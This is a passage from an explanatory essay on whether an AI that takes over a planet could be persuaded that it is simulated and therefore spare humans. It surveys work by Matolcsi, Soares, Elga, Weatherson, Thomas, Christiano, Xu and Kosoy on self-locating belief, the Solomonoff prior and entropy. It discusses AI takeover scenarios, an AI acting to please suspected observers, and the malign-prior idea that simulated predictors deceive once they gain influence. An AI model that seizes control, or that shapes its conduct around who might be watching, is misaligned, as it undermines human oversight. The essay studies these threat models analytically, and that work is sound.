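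This dispute may matter less for the AI than it seems, because even if Weatherson is right, the AI would have a wide range of credences about whether it is simulated, not confidence that it is in base reality. What it should do would then depend on how one ought to act on such a range, which is disputed. Weatherson also argues that people who see real things may have evidence that people in a vat with the same experiences lack. An AI with such evidence could reasonably be confident that it is in base reality.

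### When there are infinitely many minds

Equal credence works best when there are finitely many individuals to divide it among. Weatherson describes a woman named Morgan, of whom Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates. Each woman has a serial number written on her in invisible ink, starting with 0 for the original Morgan. If Morgan gives each number the same credence, that credence has to be 0, since any larger figure would add up to more than 1. Her credences for the individual numbers then add up to 0, even though her credence that one of them is hers is 1. This breaks countable additivity, a standard rule of probability that requires the two to match.

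The problem gets worse when Dr. Evil makes the duplicates immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and writes the number of wipes so far on their right legs. Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right. If she learned that the left number was 57, her credence should be 0, because only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers would be small enough. If she learned instead that the right number was 68, her credence should be 1, because only 68 of the infinitely many possible left numbers would be too small. The same reasoning applies to any numbers, so she knows in advance that looking at her left leg would make her sure the answer is no, and that looking at her right leg would make her sure it is yes.

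Weatherson argues that the mere possibility of infinitely many duplicates causes trouble for dividing credence equally. In another of his stories, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he spares Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him and rolls once for both, and he keeps doubling the number of new duplicates until a six comes up. The process could go on forever only if a six never came up, which has probability zero. Whenever it stops, more than half of the Odysseuses who have ever existed are tortured (one of one, two of three, four of seven, and so on). Dividing credence equally among them therefore seems to give each Odysseus a credence above 1/2 that he will be tortured, even though his chance of torture is 1/6.

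Builes would rather give up countable additivity, which he says there are independent reasons to doubt, than the indifference principle. He also offers a version of the principle that applies only to worlds with finitely many individuals in one's position. That avoids Morgan's problem, but it doesn't help an AI that believes its universe is infinite. Such a universe might contain infinitely many real AIs and infinitely many simulated ones, and then there is no fact about which are more common. One could list all of them in groups of two simulated AIs and one real one, or in groups of one simulated AI and two real ones, so the proportion would depend only on the order of the list.

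This is awkward for Matolcsi's example, which relies on many branches. He can talk about half of all branches without counting them because quantum theory gives each branch a weight. If a simulated AI inherits the full weight of the branch that contains it, the answer is still 2/3. But that replaces a count of observers with a measure, a weight that a theory gives to each observer's existence, and different measures could favor AIs in base reality.

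### AIs that are not duplicates

Dr. Evil and Dup have exactly the same experiences, but Matolcsi's simulators do not know which AIs really arise, so they could hardly copy one exactly except by luck. Elga's principle cannot be extended to near-copies by treating small differences as too small to notice. In Weatherson's counterexample, Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student named Dakota and puts all thousand people in a circle of colored rooms. The color changes gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green, so nobody can tell neighboring rooms apart. If each Dakota had to give equal credence to being in any two neighboring rooms, she would have to give the same credence to every room in the circle. But a Dakota who sees green walls knows that she is not in a red room. Weatherson suggests calling two situations similar only if each is indistinguishable from exactly the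 same situations as the other, which repairs the principle but excludes near-copies.

Matolcsi's paperclip and corkscrew maximisers, the two AIs in his story about God, are less alike than any two neighboring Dakotas. Neither can use Elga's principle to work out how likely it is to be the simulated one. The paperclip maximiser knows which of the two AIs it is because it knows that it wants paperclips. It is unsure whether it lives in a world where the AI that wants paperclips is simulated or one where that AI is real. These are different possible worlds, and Elga does not require equal credence across worlds. Builes's principle compares locations that are compatible with a person's evidence, even if they do not feel the same, but it does not require equal credence across worlds either, so it does not help here.

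Bostrom intended his bland principle to cover minds that differ. He compares being simulated with having a sequence in one's "junk" DNA that affects nothing a person can observe. If 30% of people have the sequence, someone who has not had a genetic test should have a credence of 0.3 that she has it, even though everyone's experiences are different. By the same reasoning, each maximiser should have a credence of 1/2 that it is simulated, because half of all AIs are. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson responds that if someone has particular information about whether she has a property, she should rely on that information instead of general proportions. So the comparison holds only if an AI can learn as little about whether it is simulated from wanting paperclips as a person can learn about her junk DNA from her experiences.

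Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, states this condition precisely. His argument is about people, but its form also suits AIs. It has two parts. The first, Calibration, applies when someone's only evidence is that they belong to some group, such as smokers, and that a certain ratio holds within it. If a woman knows only that she smokes and that one in fifteen smokers develops lung cancer, her odds of developing it should be 1 to 14. The members of the group do not have to be duplicates, or even much alike. The second, Admissibility, requires that the rest of her evidence make little difference.

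Thomas's principle therefore covers the two maximisers, but only conditionally. The relevant group is the two AIs that received God's message, one simulated and one real. An AI that knew only that it belonged to this group should have credence 1/2 that it is simulated. Knowing that it wants paperclips should not change that credence if paperclip maximisers are as common among simulated AIs as among real ones. But if the simulators are known to favor one kind, an AI's aims are evidence about whether it is simulated, just as the first letter of a banknote's serial number was evidence of forgery. An AI that knows nothing about the simulators' preferences could reasonably stay at 1/2. Soares objects that God's message hides the comparison between how common each kind of maximiser is among simulated AIs and among real ones.

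The same condition decides whether the 2/3 still holds after the AI learns more about its world. Matolcsi thinks that such details should not change its credence. In Thomas's terms, he is claiming that this extra evidence is admissible. Thomas notes a trade-off in choosing the group. If the AI describes the group using every detail it knows, no further evidence remains that could change the calculation, but hardly any simulated AIs may fit the description. If it uses a broad group, such as young AIs built on a single planet, the group may have many simulated members, but the AI will find it harder to be sure that the details it left out are irrelevant.

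Thomas also shows that someone can have good reason to think they are simulated without being sure that many simulations exist. To adapt his example, suppose an AI thinks that if it is in base reality, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates AIs like it and a 10% chance that simulated AIs outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. The expected ratio of simulated to real AIs is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves from Calibration that the AI's odds of being simulated should be at least as high as this expected ratio, provided the rest of its evidence is admissible and the group is finite. Its credence that it is simulated should therefore be at least 10/11, or about 0.91, even though it thinks that if it is real, there are probably no simulations of AIs like it.

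This result depends on applying the 10% only to the case where the AI is real. If the AI instead had an overall credence of 0.1 that simulated AIs outnumber real ones by 100 to 1, and was otherwise sure that no AIs were simulated, its credence that it was simulated would be 0.1 × 100/101, or slightly under 0.1. Thomas applies the 10% this way because ordinary evidence about technology and history is evidence about base reality only if one lives there. Someone in a simulation learns about the simulated world, which might be quite different from base reality.

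Thomas's argument fits people better than a rogue AI. If we are in base reality, our descendants might one day simulate people like us, but a rogue AI in base reality has defeated the civilisation that might have run the simulations. Suppose again that there is only one civilisation and one history. If the AI is real, nobody will simulate it, so the expected ratio is 0 and Thomas's result gives it no reason to think that it is simulated. To get a ratio of 2, as in Matolcsi's example, the AI must believe that civilisations like its makers' succeeded elsewhere, in other branches or on distant planets.

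## Whether base reality is the simpler explanation

Soares gives more weight to situations that take fewer bits to describe, instead of counting the AIs in each. An AI can therefore have more reason to think it is in base reality than to think it is one of several simulated AIs with exactly the same experiences. Premise 4 of his argument, that picking out one simulation takes many extra bits, relies on this method. But the method does not obviously favor base reality, and several people who have studied it closely think it could favor simulation.

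### The Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, devised the formal version of the simplicity prior in the 1960s. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how it works. Choose a programming language and consider every program that can run in it without any input. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The prior probability of a string of digits x is the total weight of all the programs that print it:

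P(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that prints x.

Suppose someone has seen the digits 0101010101 and wants to predict the next one. A program that prints "01" over and over might be 12 bits long. A program that prints "01" five times and then only 1s might be 17 bits long, because it also has to encode when the pattern changes and to what. Both fit the ten digits, but the 12-bit program is five bits shorter, so it has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the credence that the next digit is 0 would be 32/33, or about 0.97. The number of programs matters as well as their length. If 32 17-bit programs all printed the ten digits followed by a 1, together they would have as much weight as the 12-bit program, and the next digit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1.

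An AI can apply the same method to itself by treating everything it has observed as one long string of digits. A program that printed the string from a stored copy would be at least as long as the string. A much shorter program might contain the laws of physics and a simple starting state, calculate the history of a whole universe, and print whatever reached the AI's sensors. To find the AI's observations within that universe, the program needs a set of instructions called a pointer. The pointer adds to the program's length, so the prior ranks positions within a world as well as worlds. Two AIs in the same world can therefore get different weights even if their experiences feel exactly the same, which Elga's principle forbids.

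### Pointing at an AI

In the exchange between Soares and Matolcsi, a commenter called dxu used the Solomonoff prior to argue that the AI should believe it is in base reality. A direct program for the AI's observations calculates a branching quantum universe, picks a branch, and reads off what an AI in that branch observes. A simulation program also calculates a branching universe, but it picks a branch where a civilisation has spread across space, finds one of that civilisation's simulations, and reads off the observations from inside it. According to dxu, the simulation program is longer because it has to do everything the direct program does and then take an additional step. If that step takes 30 bits, the direct program has about a billion times the weight. Soares said he basically endorsed this argument.

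Matolcsi thought that dxu had counted the steps needed to locate an AI in only one of the two cases, real or simulated. To locate an AI in base reality, a program must specify the branch, the Earth, and the AI's time and place on Earth. To locate a simulated AI, it must specify the branch, the planet where the server stands, and the AI's time and place on the simulated Earth. He thought these descriptions were equally long. For instance, if the universe contains 2⁷⁰ planets, picking out either the Earth or the server's planet takes 70 bits.

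The simulation program may still need extra instructions to translate the contents of the server's memory into the observations of an AI in a simulated world. The direct program also has to read a computer's memory, since an AI in base reality runs on a computer too. But a simulated AI may run on a simulated computer inside a real one, which adds a second layer to decode. Matolcsi's fallback plan, to watch real planets where life evolves and builds its own AI, removes that layer because such an AI would be as physical as one on Earth. Finding its planet would take no more bits than finding any other. He was fairly sure that running the simulation on a computer made no difference either.

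Soares wrote that he would agree with Matolcsi if the simulators had only one simulation they could run. He thought the additional bits came from the choice among the 2ᴺ AIs they might simulate, which suggests that he did not see the pointer itself as the problem. N depends on how well the simulators can match the AIs that really arise.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about these questions since the 1990s, made a comparison like Matolcsi's but more detailed, which Cole Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Dai imagines a civilisation on a planet called Predictoria, and another universe, Adversaria, which has the same laws of physics but may have started in a different state. Adversaria's inhabitants have colonised their universe and run a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each a full-scale physical reconstruction.

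| Part of the program | For the real Predictoria | For one reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | The shared laws | The shared laws |
| Starting state | Predictoria's universe | Adversaria's universe |
| Pointer | To the planet | To one reconstruction |

The program for a reconstruction does not have to describe the simulators, their machines or their motives, because these all develop from Adversaria's starting state under the laws of physics. Dai concludes that the two programs are about equally long, and that the trillion reconstructions therefore far outweigh the original. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so the reconstructions together would weigh as much as the original even if each needed a pointer 40 bits longer. His conclusion also requires that civilisations at Predictoria's stage are fairly likely to run such simulations later. He accepts that some will not, but thinks the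 number of simulations each willing civilisation can run more than makes up for this.

### Adding up the simulations

The prior sums over programs, so many long programs can together outweigh a single short one. dxu anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, most simulations take place long after the AI's time, when the universe has split into exponentially more branches, so specifying the right one takes more bits. Second, many of those branches contain no spacefaring civilisation, or none that wants to simulate its ancestors, or none whose simulation exactly reproduces the AI's observations.

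Having to specify a later branch makes each simulation program longer, but it does not reduce the programs' total weight. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify either the branch where the AI takes over or the branch where the civilisation succeeds. By the time the successful civilisation runs its simulations, its branch has split into 2⁵⁰ later branches of equal weight. Specifying one of them takes 150 bits, so a simulation program for that branch has only 2⁻⁵⁰ times the weight of the direct program. But if every later branch contains one simulation with the AI's observations, there are 2⁵⁰ such programs, and together they have the same weight as the direct program. The splitting also cancels out when branches are weighted as in quantum theory.

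A late date adds little complexity in itself. Specifying a moment a thousand times further from the big bang takes about ten more bits, or fewer if the number is easy to describe. The shortage of suitable civilisations also has only a modest effect. If only one later branch in a hundred contains a civilisation willing and able to run simulations, the total falls by a factor of a hundred, but a hundred simulations in each such branch would restore it.

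dxu's remaining requirement is that a simulation exactly reproduce the AI's observations. This could count heavily against the simulation hypothesis, since an AI observes an enormous number of details and the simulators would have to get them all right. Matolcsi answers that base reality also has to produce exactly those details, and that the AI has no idea how likely base reality was to do so. dxu's argument can succeed only if simulators are much less likely than physics to produce the details, and comparing pointers cannot show that.

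### Measure and UDASSA

Some writers have turned this way of weighing positions into a general theory of self-locating belief called UDASSA. The name combines the "universal distribution", another name for the Solomonoff prior, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Dai proposed the theory on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and Hal Finney, a computer scientist, later wrote summaries of it. In Finney's version, a person should think of herself as a moment of experience selected from all those that exist, with moments of greater measure more likely to be selected. A moment's measure is the total weight of the programs that produce it, and moments that take fewer bits to describe have more measure. Dai has since rejected the theory.

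In the earlier example of one AI in base reality and two simulated AIs, all with exactly the same experiences, Elga's principle gives each AI a credence of 2/3 that it is simulated. If the shortest pointer to each simulated AI is three bits longer than the pointer to the real one, each simulated AI has an eighth of the real AI's measure, and the two together have a quarter of it. Under UDASSA, each AI should then have a credence of 0.2 that it is simulated. The two simulated AIs reason in the same way as the real one, so they are also 80% confident that they are in base reality, even though they are not. It would take eight such simulated AIs to raise the credence in being simulated to 1/2.

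Unequal weights have the advantage of working even for infinitely many minds. Morgan, the woman with infinitely many duplicates, could not give each serial number the same credence without breaking countable additivity. If she gives longer numbers less credence, the credences can add up to 1, as they should. An AI that believes its universe contains infinitely many real and simulated AIs can likewise compare the total measure of each kind without choosing an order to count them in.

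The disadvantage is that measure can depend on things that seem irrelevant. Suppose a million identical simulated AIs run on servers numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and the shortest pointer to each contains its server's number in binary. The number 1 takes one binary digit and 738,291 takes 20. If we ignore the bits needed to mark where a number ends, the AI on server 1 has over half a million times the measure of the AI on server 738,291. An AI that did not know its number would have a credence of about 5% that it was on server 1. If all million AIs bet at those odds that they were on server 1, one would win and 999,999 would lose. Bostrom defended his indifference principle partly by pointing out that people who follow it mostly win such bets.

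Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has used UDASSA to argue that a mind's measure depends on the amount of hardware running it. He imagines a mind on a computer whose circuits are two atoms thick. Splitting the computer into two, each one atom thick, doesn't change the number of ways to point at the mind, so the thick computer must already have had twice the measure of a thin one. If that is right, minds in efficient simulations have less measure. Each mind simulated on Bostrom's planet-sized computer would use very little matter for very little time, and pointing to it might take many more bits.

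Christiano assumes that the shortest pointer picks out atoms. It might instead pick out computations, in which case a thick computer would count no more than a thin one. A pointer might also start from some landmark, such as the largest structure in a galaxy, and simulators who wanted their AI to have more measure could run it there. Nobody has worked out what the shortest pointer to a mind looks like. The most natural program may not even have separate parts for the world and the pointer, since combining the two could make it shorter. UDASSA therefore allows an AI in base reality to have more measure than its simulated counterparts, but does not show that it does.

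### How simplicity could favor the simulators

Christiano has also argued that the Solomonoff prior can give a lot of weight to simulators. Xu explains the idea with an invented programming language in which programmers have to type every character ten times. The language can also run ordinary code inside quotation marks, so the shortest way to write nearly any program is to type the command for running quoted code, with each character repeated ten times, and put the rest in quotation marks. The shortest program for a task may therefore work by running another system that does the task.

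Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a woman will type next. A program could simulate the woman and her room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and print what the woman types in their simulation. That would take a vast amount of computation, but a program's weight depends only on its length. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, the program that simulates it might be the shortest.

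The argument has four steps.

1. Very short programs can produce universes where intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings will work out that their universe is simple, and that anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior will therefore give weight to what happens in it.
3. They will want to influence decisions in other universes, so they will simulate the moments when someone uses the prior to make an important decision.
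4. They will make correct predictions until their predictions have enough weight, and then change them to get the decision they want.

For the first step, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. Its rules take six bytes in a suitable language. He guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take another eight bytes, and instructions for reading a result off the grid would take two. That makes 16 bytes, though he gives a range of 10 to 1,000. The observations of someone making an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so even 1,000 more would add little to a program that had to account for all of them.

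The beings save bits on the pointer. A direct program has to specify one sensor, on one planet, at one time, out of everything in the universe. The beings simulate only the moments that interest them, so much of this is already specified. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior in which the beings' own universe is simple, and that about one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest narrows the search by a factor of a billion to a trillion, which saves about 30 to 40 bits. dxu treated the search for a simulation as adding bits, but on this argument it could take fewer bits than finding the sensor directly.

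A young AI about to take control of a planet is at the sort of moment simulators would pick. If it used the Solomonoff prior, it might therefore conclude that it was simulated, even though it preferred simple explanations as strongly as Soares thinks it should. But the beings in Christiano's argument live in a different and simpler universe, and he doesn't claim in the argument that they want an AI to leave people alive. Matolcsi's simulators live in a universe with the same physics as the AI's, so they could save bits only by choosing to simulate AIs at the point of takeover, not through simpler laws.

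Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argues in a review of Xu's essay that the problem extends beyond the Solomonoff prior. In her story, seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence and ask it to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, which are simple and give no hint of a simulation. But it keeps wondering why it is the summoned being rather than anyone or anything else in that world. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one from the point of view of its most important inhabitant. The simulation hypothesis therefore explains why it is that inhabitant, and it sets out to please the simulators. Kosoy thinks an AI would reason like this if it preferred simple explanations, treated a hypothesis as a prediction of its own observations, and could estimate what other civilisations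 are like.

Matolcsi also thinks the argument does not need the Solomonoff prior. Two months after his proposal, he returned to it in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), with an example in which people ask an honest superintelligent oracle whether they would later approve of going to war with a neighboring alien civilisation. By any normal calculation, they would win and be glad they had fought. But the oracle considers Bostrom's argument and whether it is more likely to be in a simulation, where that calculation might not apply.

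### Objections to the argument for simulators

Michael Cohen objects that the beings could not know how to influence the prior. In his view, nothing inside a simulated universe can detect the output of the program running it, so the beings could understand all their physics and still have no idea which events the program prints. In a comment under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen gives the example of a program with 80 output instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. The beings would face 3⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and intelligence would not help them guess.

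Christiano replies that the beings need only do better than an ordinary camera on Earth, whose builders weren't trying to get a program to print its images. Very few of the ways to read digits out of a universe would happen to read that camera. The beings could cover far more of those ways by writing their message in many places at once, with star-sized clumps of matter, record-breaking high-energy experiments or a quadrillion cameras. He concedes that the camera exists earlier in history and has fewer interesting things around it for a program to find instead, but he thinks both advantages are small. Matolcsi's simulators have an easier task than Christiano's beings, because they do not need to send anyone a message. But a simulated AI's weight still depends on how easily a program can find it, and the simulators could know as little about that as Cohen says.

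Xu also considers the objection that different groups of beings might want opposite things, so that their efforts would cancel out. He replies that a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that a single simple universe might have most of the influence. Another objection is that a program that predicts well and then deceives must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that nobody has to write the deception into the program, because the beings come up with it themselves. He takes more seriously the objection that simulating other universes in detail would take computing resources that the beings could use for something they value, so they might decide not to do it.

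Wyeth once rejected Christiano's argument but now thinks it contains no obvious logical error. He still doubts its conclusion because the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing universes they will never visit. He also points out that each important moment that passes without anything strange happening is some evidence against simulators who intervene at such moments. Such uneventful moments are not evidence against Matolcsi's simulators, who only watch until the AI has made its choice.

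Wyeth traces the argument to an assumption in Solomonoff's method that the predictor is not part of the world. An AI that used the method would not expect to be running on a computer, and would be as surprised to find itself inside a robot as inside a star. He compares it to someone who reasons that she could so easily have been a rock that a creator must have wanted her to exist. The simulation hypothesis seems to save bits because it removes this surprise. An AI that assumed observations belong to observers would be less surprised to begin with, so the simulation hypothesis would save it fewer bits. It could still be surprised to find itself at such an important moment in history, which simulators would explain.

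Wyeth guesses that the prior would probably not mislead anyone in practice. One commenter on Kosoy's review suggested building an AI that does not act when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped at every slight conflict would never act. If it tolerated slight conflicts, Kosoy said, it would act on the simulation hypotheses, because they would seem astronomically more likely than the alternatives. The commenter replied that he could hardly imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, because he would still doubt whether it was the right thing to be thinking about.

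### What no AI can calculate

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody can calculate the Solomonoff prior. To add up the weights, a computer would have to find every program that prints the observations, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print anything more. Nobody has written the direct program or the simulation program either, so when dxu calls one longer and Matolcsi calls them equally long, both are guessing from descriptions in ordinary language.

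An AI could use a limited version of the prior that it can calculate, but this may change the question. A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests considering only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. Another replies that our universe takes so much computation that a time limit would usually exclude it. The limit would then exclude both of dxu's programs, leaving the AI with programs that predict its observations by shortcuts. Xu discusses the speed prior, a gentler alternative that also penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time. A simulation program that ran a thousand times as long as the direct program would be penalized by about ten more bits. That slightly favors base reality, but a thousand simulations would cancel the advantage.

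The choice of programming language could matter far more than the arguments about pointers, which concern much smaller numbers of bits. Xu reports that the shortest programs for the Game of Life are 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes long, depending on the language. The range is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which changes the weight by a factor of 2⁷²⁰.

The usual defence of the prior is that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through a translator of fixed length, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for any task by at most a fixed amount. Given enough observations, people who start with different languages will make nearly the same predictions. But this is little help to an AI that wonders whether it is simulated. If the direct program and the simulation program both print exactly what the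 AI observes, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so any advantage the language gave one of them at the start will remain, however much evidence the AI gathers.

If an AI uses its predictions to choose actions, its initial bias can also last forever, because it may never try the actions that would correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a version of the Solomonoff prior. With one badly chosen prior and a finite lifetime, AIXI regards every action as equally good. Adding a drive to explore can reduce the problem. But Matolcsi's simulators withdraw their offer if the AI starts by testing whether it is in a simulation, so the AI may have to choose before exploration could help.

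Pruss (2026), a philosopher, writes that we would ideally use a language whose basic terms match nature's own divisions, but we do not know that language, so we have to choose one arbitrarily. Dai asks in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* whether complexity might be subjective, since nobody seems able to define it without first choosing a machine to run the programs. Two AIs could therefore apply the prior correctly to the same evidence and reach different conclusions. An AI whose language had a short command for finding simulations could conclude that it was simulated, while an AI with a different language could conclude that it was in base reality.

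## Whether the simulators can match the AIs that really arise

The extra bits in Soares's argument come from the simulators having to guess which AIs arise in base reality. Matolcsi made his proposal in the post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), and he and Soares argued in the comments about how good those guesses could be.

### Soares's estimate

If p is an AI's probability of being in base reality, Soares put its probability of being in a simulation at about

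p × 2⁻ᴺ,

where N is the entropy of the distribution from which the simulators draw their AIs.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A draw from eight equally likely histories has an entropy of three bits. When some histories are likelier than others, a history with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, and the entropy is the average:

H(Q) = the sum of Q(x) × log₂(1/Q(x)) over every history x.

Here Q(x) is the probability that a given simulation has history x. If one history has a probability of 1/2 and two others have 1/4 each, encoding them takes one, two and two bits respectively, and the entropy is 1.5 bits.

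Soares thought the simulators could not afford to run enough simulations to offset this factor, because they would owe each simulated AI ten planets.

### The gas in the chamber

To show why N should be large, Soares compared the simulators to someone guessing the positions of the molecules in a gas. The gas starts in one corner of a chamber and spreads to fill it. Anyone who measures its temperature and pressure can easily write down a plausible arrangement of the molecules. But if you ran the physics backward from that arrangement, the molecules would almost certainly not gather in the corner. The laws of physics turn each starting arrangement into exactly one later arrangement, so the arrangements the gas could have reached from the corner are no more numerous than the starting ones, and the plausible arrangements vastly outnumber them.

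Suppose the corner was an eighth of the chamber. Locating a molecule that could be anywhere in the chamber takes three more bits than locating one confined to the corner. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so someone who guesses from temperature and pressure alone is about 2 × 10²⁴ bits more uncertain than the physics requires.

In the analogy, the big bang is the gas in the corner, and the simulators are trying to guess what became of it some 13 billion years later. They can invent a civilisation that looks plausible, but Soares doubted that they could pick out the ones that physics produces. Starting the simulation a little earlier would hardly help. Someone who guessed how the gas was arranged ten minutes ago, when it was slightly more compressed, and simulated those ten minutes would still be almost as uncertain. Soares thought the simulators would have to start from roughly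 the big bang. He also compared the real branches to thin, wiggly curves etched all over a disk. Drawing a curve that looks right through a random point on the disk is easy, but choosing only points that lie on the real curves is much harder.

The simulators would not have to guess if they had the rogue AI's code. But a civilisation that has that code is usually about to lose control of the AI, so few such civilisations survive to run simulations. Branches that split off generations earlier are more likely to survive, but they know less about which AI took over in the branches that lost control.

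Soares estimated this for a variant of the plan without simulations, in which the survivors use their own resources to make whatever the AI in a doomed branch wants. Each bit of uncertainty about that AI halves what they can offer it. At around 75 bits, a civilisation that used its whole universe could not offer the AI the value of one star. Soares guessed that a distant branch of humanity would still have at least 50 bits of uncertainty after using a great deal of its resources to improve its models. If only one such branch in a billion survived, that would add another 30 bits, bringing the total to at least 80. He thought 1,000 bits was also a reasonable guess. Simulations could not make up for that much uncertainty, because the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ protons, or roughly 2²⁶⁶, so even a simulation for every proton would offset only 266 bits.

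### Matolcsi's reply

Matolcsi answers that the AI does not know which worlds really arise either, so it should give the world it sees only about a 2⁻ᴺ chance of being one that physics would produce. The probability that it is in base reality is then p × 2⁻ᴺ instead of p. The probability that it is in a simulation already includes the same factor, so the factors cancel and his credence of 2/3 is unchanged.

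Another commenter had raised a worry like Soares's. If it takes 100 bits to pick out one rogue AI among all those that might arise, the simulators would need about 2¹⁰⁰ simulations to cover them all, and the universe does not contain enough planets for that many. Matolcsi replied that no single civilisation has to cover them all. Each could use a quantum random device to choose which AI to simulate, so that every possible choice comes up in some branch. A particular AI would then arise in about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the branches where AIs take over, and the survivors would simulate it in about the same fraction of the branches where they succeed, so the 100 bits would not change the AI's odds of being in a simulation.

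This reply assumes that the device picks each AI about as often as physics produces it. In a footnote to his post, Matolcsi wrote that a civilisation spread across the universe could probably sample AIs fairly accurately by simulating how people come to build them. Soares used his gas analogy to argue that it could not.

### The odds for one history

Counting AIs shows what each man got right. Let P(x) be the probability that a real AI has history x, and let k be the number of simulated AIs for each real one. Out of a million real AIs, about 1,000,000 × P(x) have history x. There are k million simulated AIs to go with them, of which about k × 1,000,000 × Q(x) have the same history. An AI that knows its own history, and gives equal credence to being each AI that shares it, should therefore hold these odds that it is simulated:

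odds of simulated to real = k × Q(x) / P(x).

If there are infinitely many AIs, the weights of branches can take the place of the counts, and the formula stays the same.

In bits, the formula becomes

log₂(odds) = log₂(k) − [log₂(1/Q(x)) − log₂(1/P(x))].

The part in square brackets is the penalty for being in a simulation, which is the number of bits needed to pick out history x among the simulators' AIs minus the number needed among real AIs. If Q(x) is 1/8 and P(x) is 1/2, picking out x takes three bits among the simulators' AIs and one bit among real AIs. The penalty is then two bits, and the odds are a quarter of k.

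Soares's estimate included the first of these numbers but not the second. Matolcsi was right that specifying one history out of many also takes bits for an AI in base reality. But he treated the two numbers as equal, which is true only if the simulators produce history x exactly as often as physics does.

The average penalty for real AIs is

H(P, Q) − H(P).

H(P) is the entropy of the base distribution. H(P, Q) is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to pick out a real AI's history using the simulators' probabilities:

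H(P, Q) = the sum of P(x) × log₂(1/Q(x)) over every history x.

The difference between the two is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Soares was therefore right that any mismatch gives real AIs, on average, some evidence that they are real, provided they know both distributions. An individual real AI can still get evidence that it is simulated, for example if the simulators produce its history ten times as often as physics does. Simulated AIs get, on average, evidence that they are simulated, because more of them have the histories that the simulators overproduce.

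Entropy alone therefore cannot serve as N. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely histories and the simulators know nature's proportions perfectly. The entropy of their distribution is 100 bits, but the penalty is zero. If they instead run one history over and over, the entropy is zero, but a real AI that had any other history and knew what they were doing could be certain that it was not in one of their simulations. Later in the exchange, Soares described N as the cross-entropy. That gives the right answer in the second case, but still gives a penalty of 100 bits in the first, because it does not subtract the entropy of P.

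### A thousand real histories among a billion plausible ones

Suppose physics produces 2¹⁰ (1,024) histories equally often. The simulators cannot narrow the possibilities down that far, so they draw at random from 2³⁰ plausible histories (just over a billion), which include all the real ones. They run two simulations for each real AI, so k is 2. The entropy of P is 10 bits and the cross-entropy is 30 bits, so the average penalty is 20 bits.

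A real AI that knows P can see that its own history is one of the 1,024. Its odds of being in a simulation are

2 × 2⁻³⁰ / 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁹,

or 1 in 524,288. To check this by counting, take 1,048,576 real AIs. The simulators run 2,097,152 simulations to go with them, but only about one simulation in a million happens to land on a real history. That makes about two simulated AIs with real histories, against more than a million real AIs. The other two million or so simulated AIs have histories that physics never produces, and any of them that knew P would recognise at once that it was in a simulation.

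An AI that knows no more than the simulators do cannot use any of this. It can tell that its history is one of the billion plausible ones, but not whether it is one of the 1,024. As far as it knows, any particular history is as likely to turn up in base reality as in a simulation, so its odds of being simulated stay at 2 to 1, a credence of 2/3. That credence is well calibrated, because two-thirds of the AIs in the example are simulated. The AI should also think there is about a one-in-three chance that its history is real, since its history is almost certainly real if the AI is in base reality and almost certainly not real if the AI is simulated.

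Most AIs would fall between these two. The table shows what happens if an AI can narrow the real histories down to a shorter list of equally plausible candidates and finds its own history on it.

| Histories the AI thinks might be real | Its advantage over the simulators | Odds of simulated to real | Credence that it is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2³⁰, the same as the simulators | None | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
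| 2²⁹ | 1 bit | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 2²⁵ | 5 bits | 1 to 16 | 0.06 |
| 2¹⁰, all of them real | 20 bits | 1 to 524,288 | 0.000002 |

The AI's credence therefore depends on whether it knows more than the simulators about what physics produces, and a small advantage would make a large difference. Matolcsi saw no reason to expect a young AI to know more about this than superintelligent simulators. If the AI found a quick way to tell a real history from an invented one, the simulators could presumably find it too and use it to improve their list.

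An AI also has to observe the details that separate real histories from invented ones. Suppose the billion histories fall into 1,024 groups of equal size, with one real history in each, and the AI can see only which group its history is in. Physics produces every group equally often, and so do the simulators. Even an AI that knew P perfectly would then stay at 2/3, because its evidence would fit both hypotheses equally well. In general, the average penalty cannot grow when an AI sees less detail, and it often shrinks.

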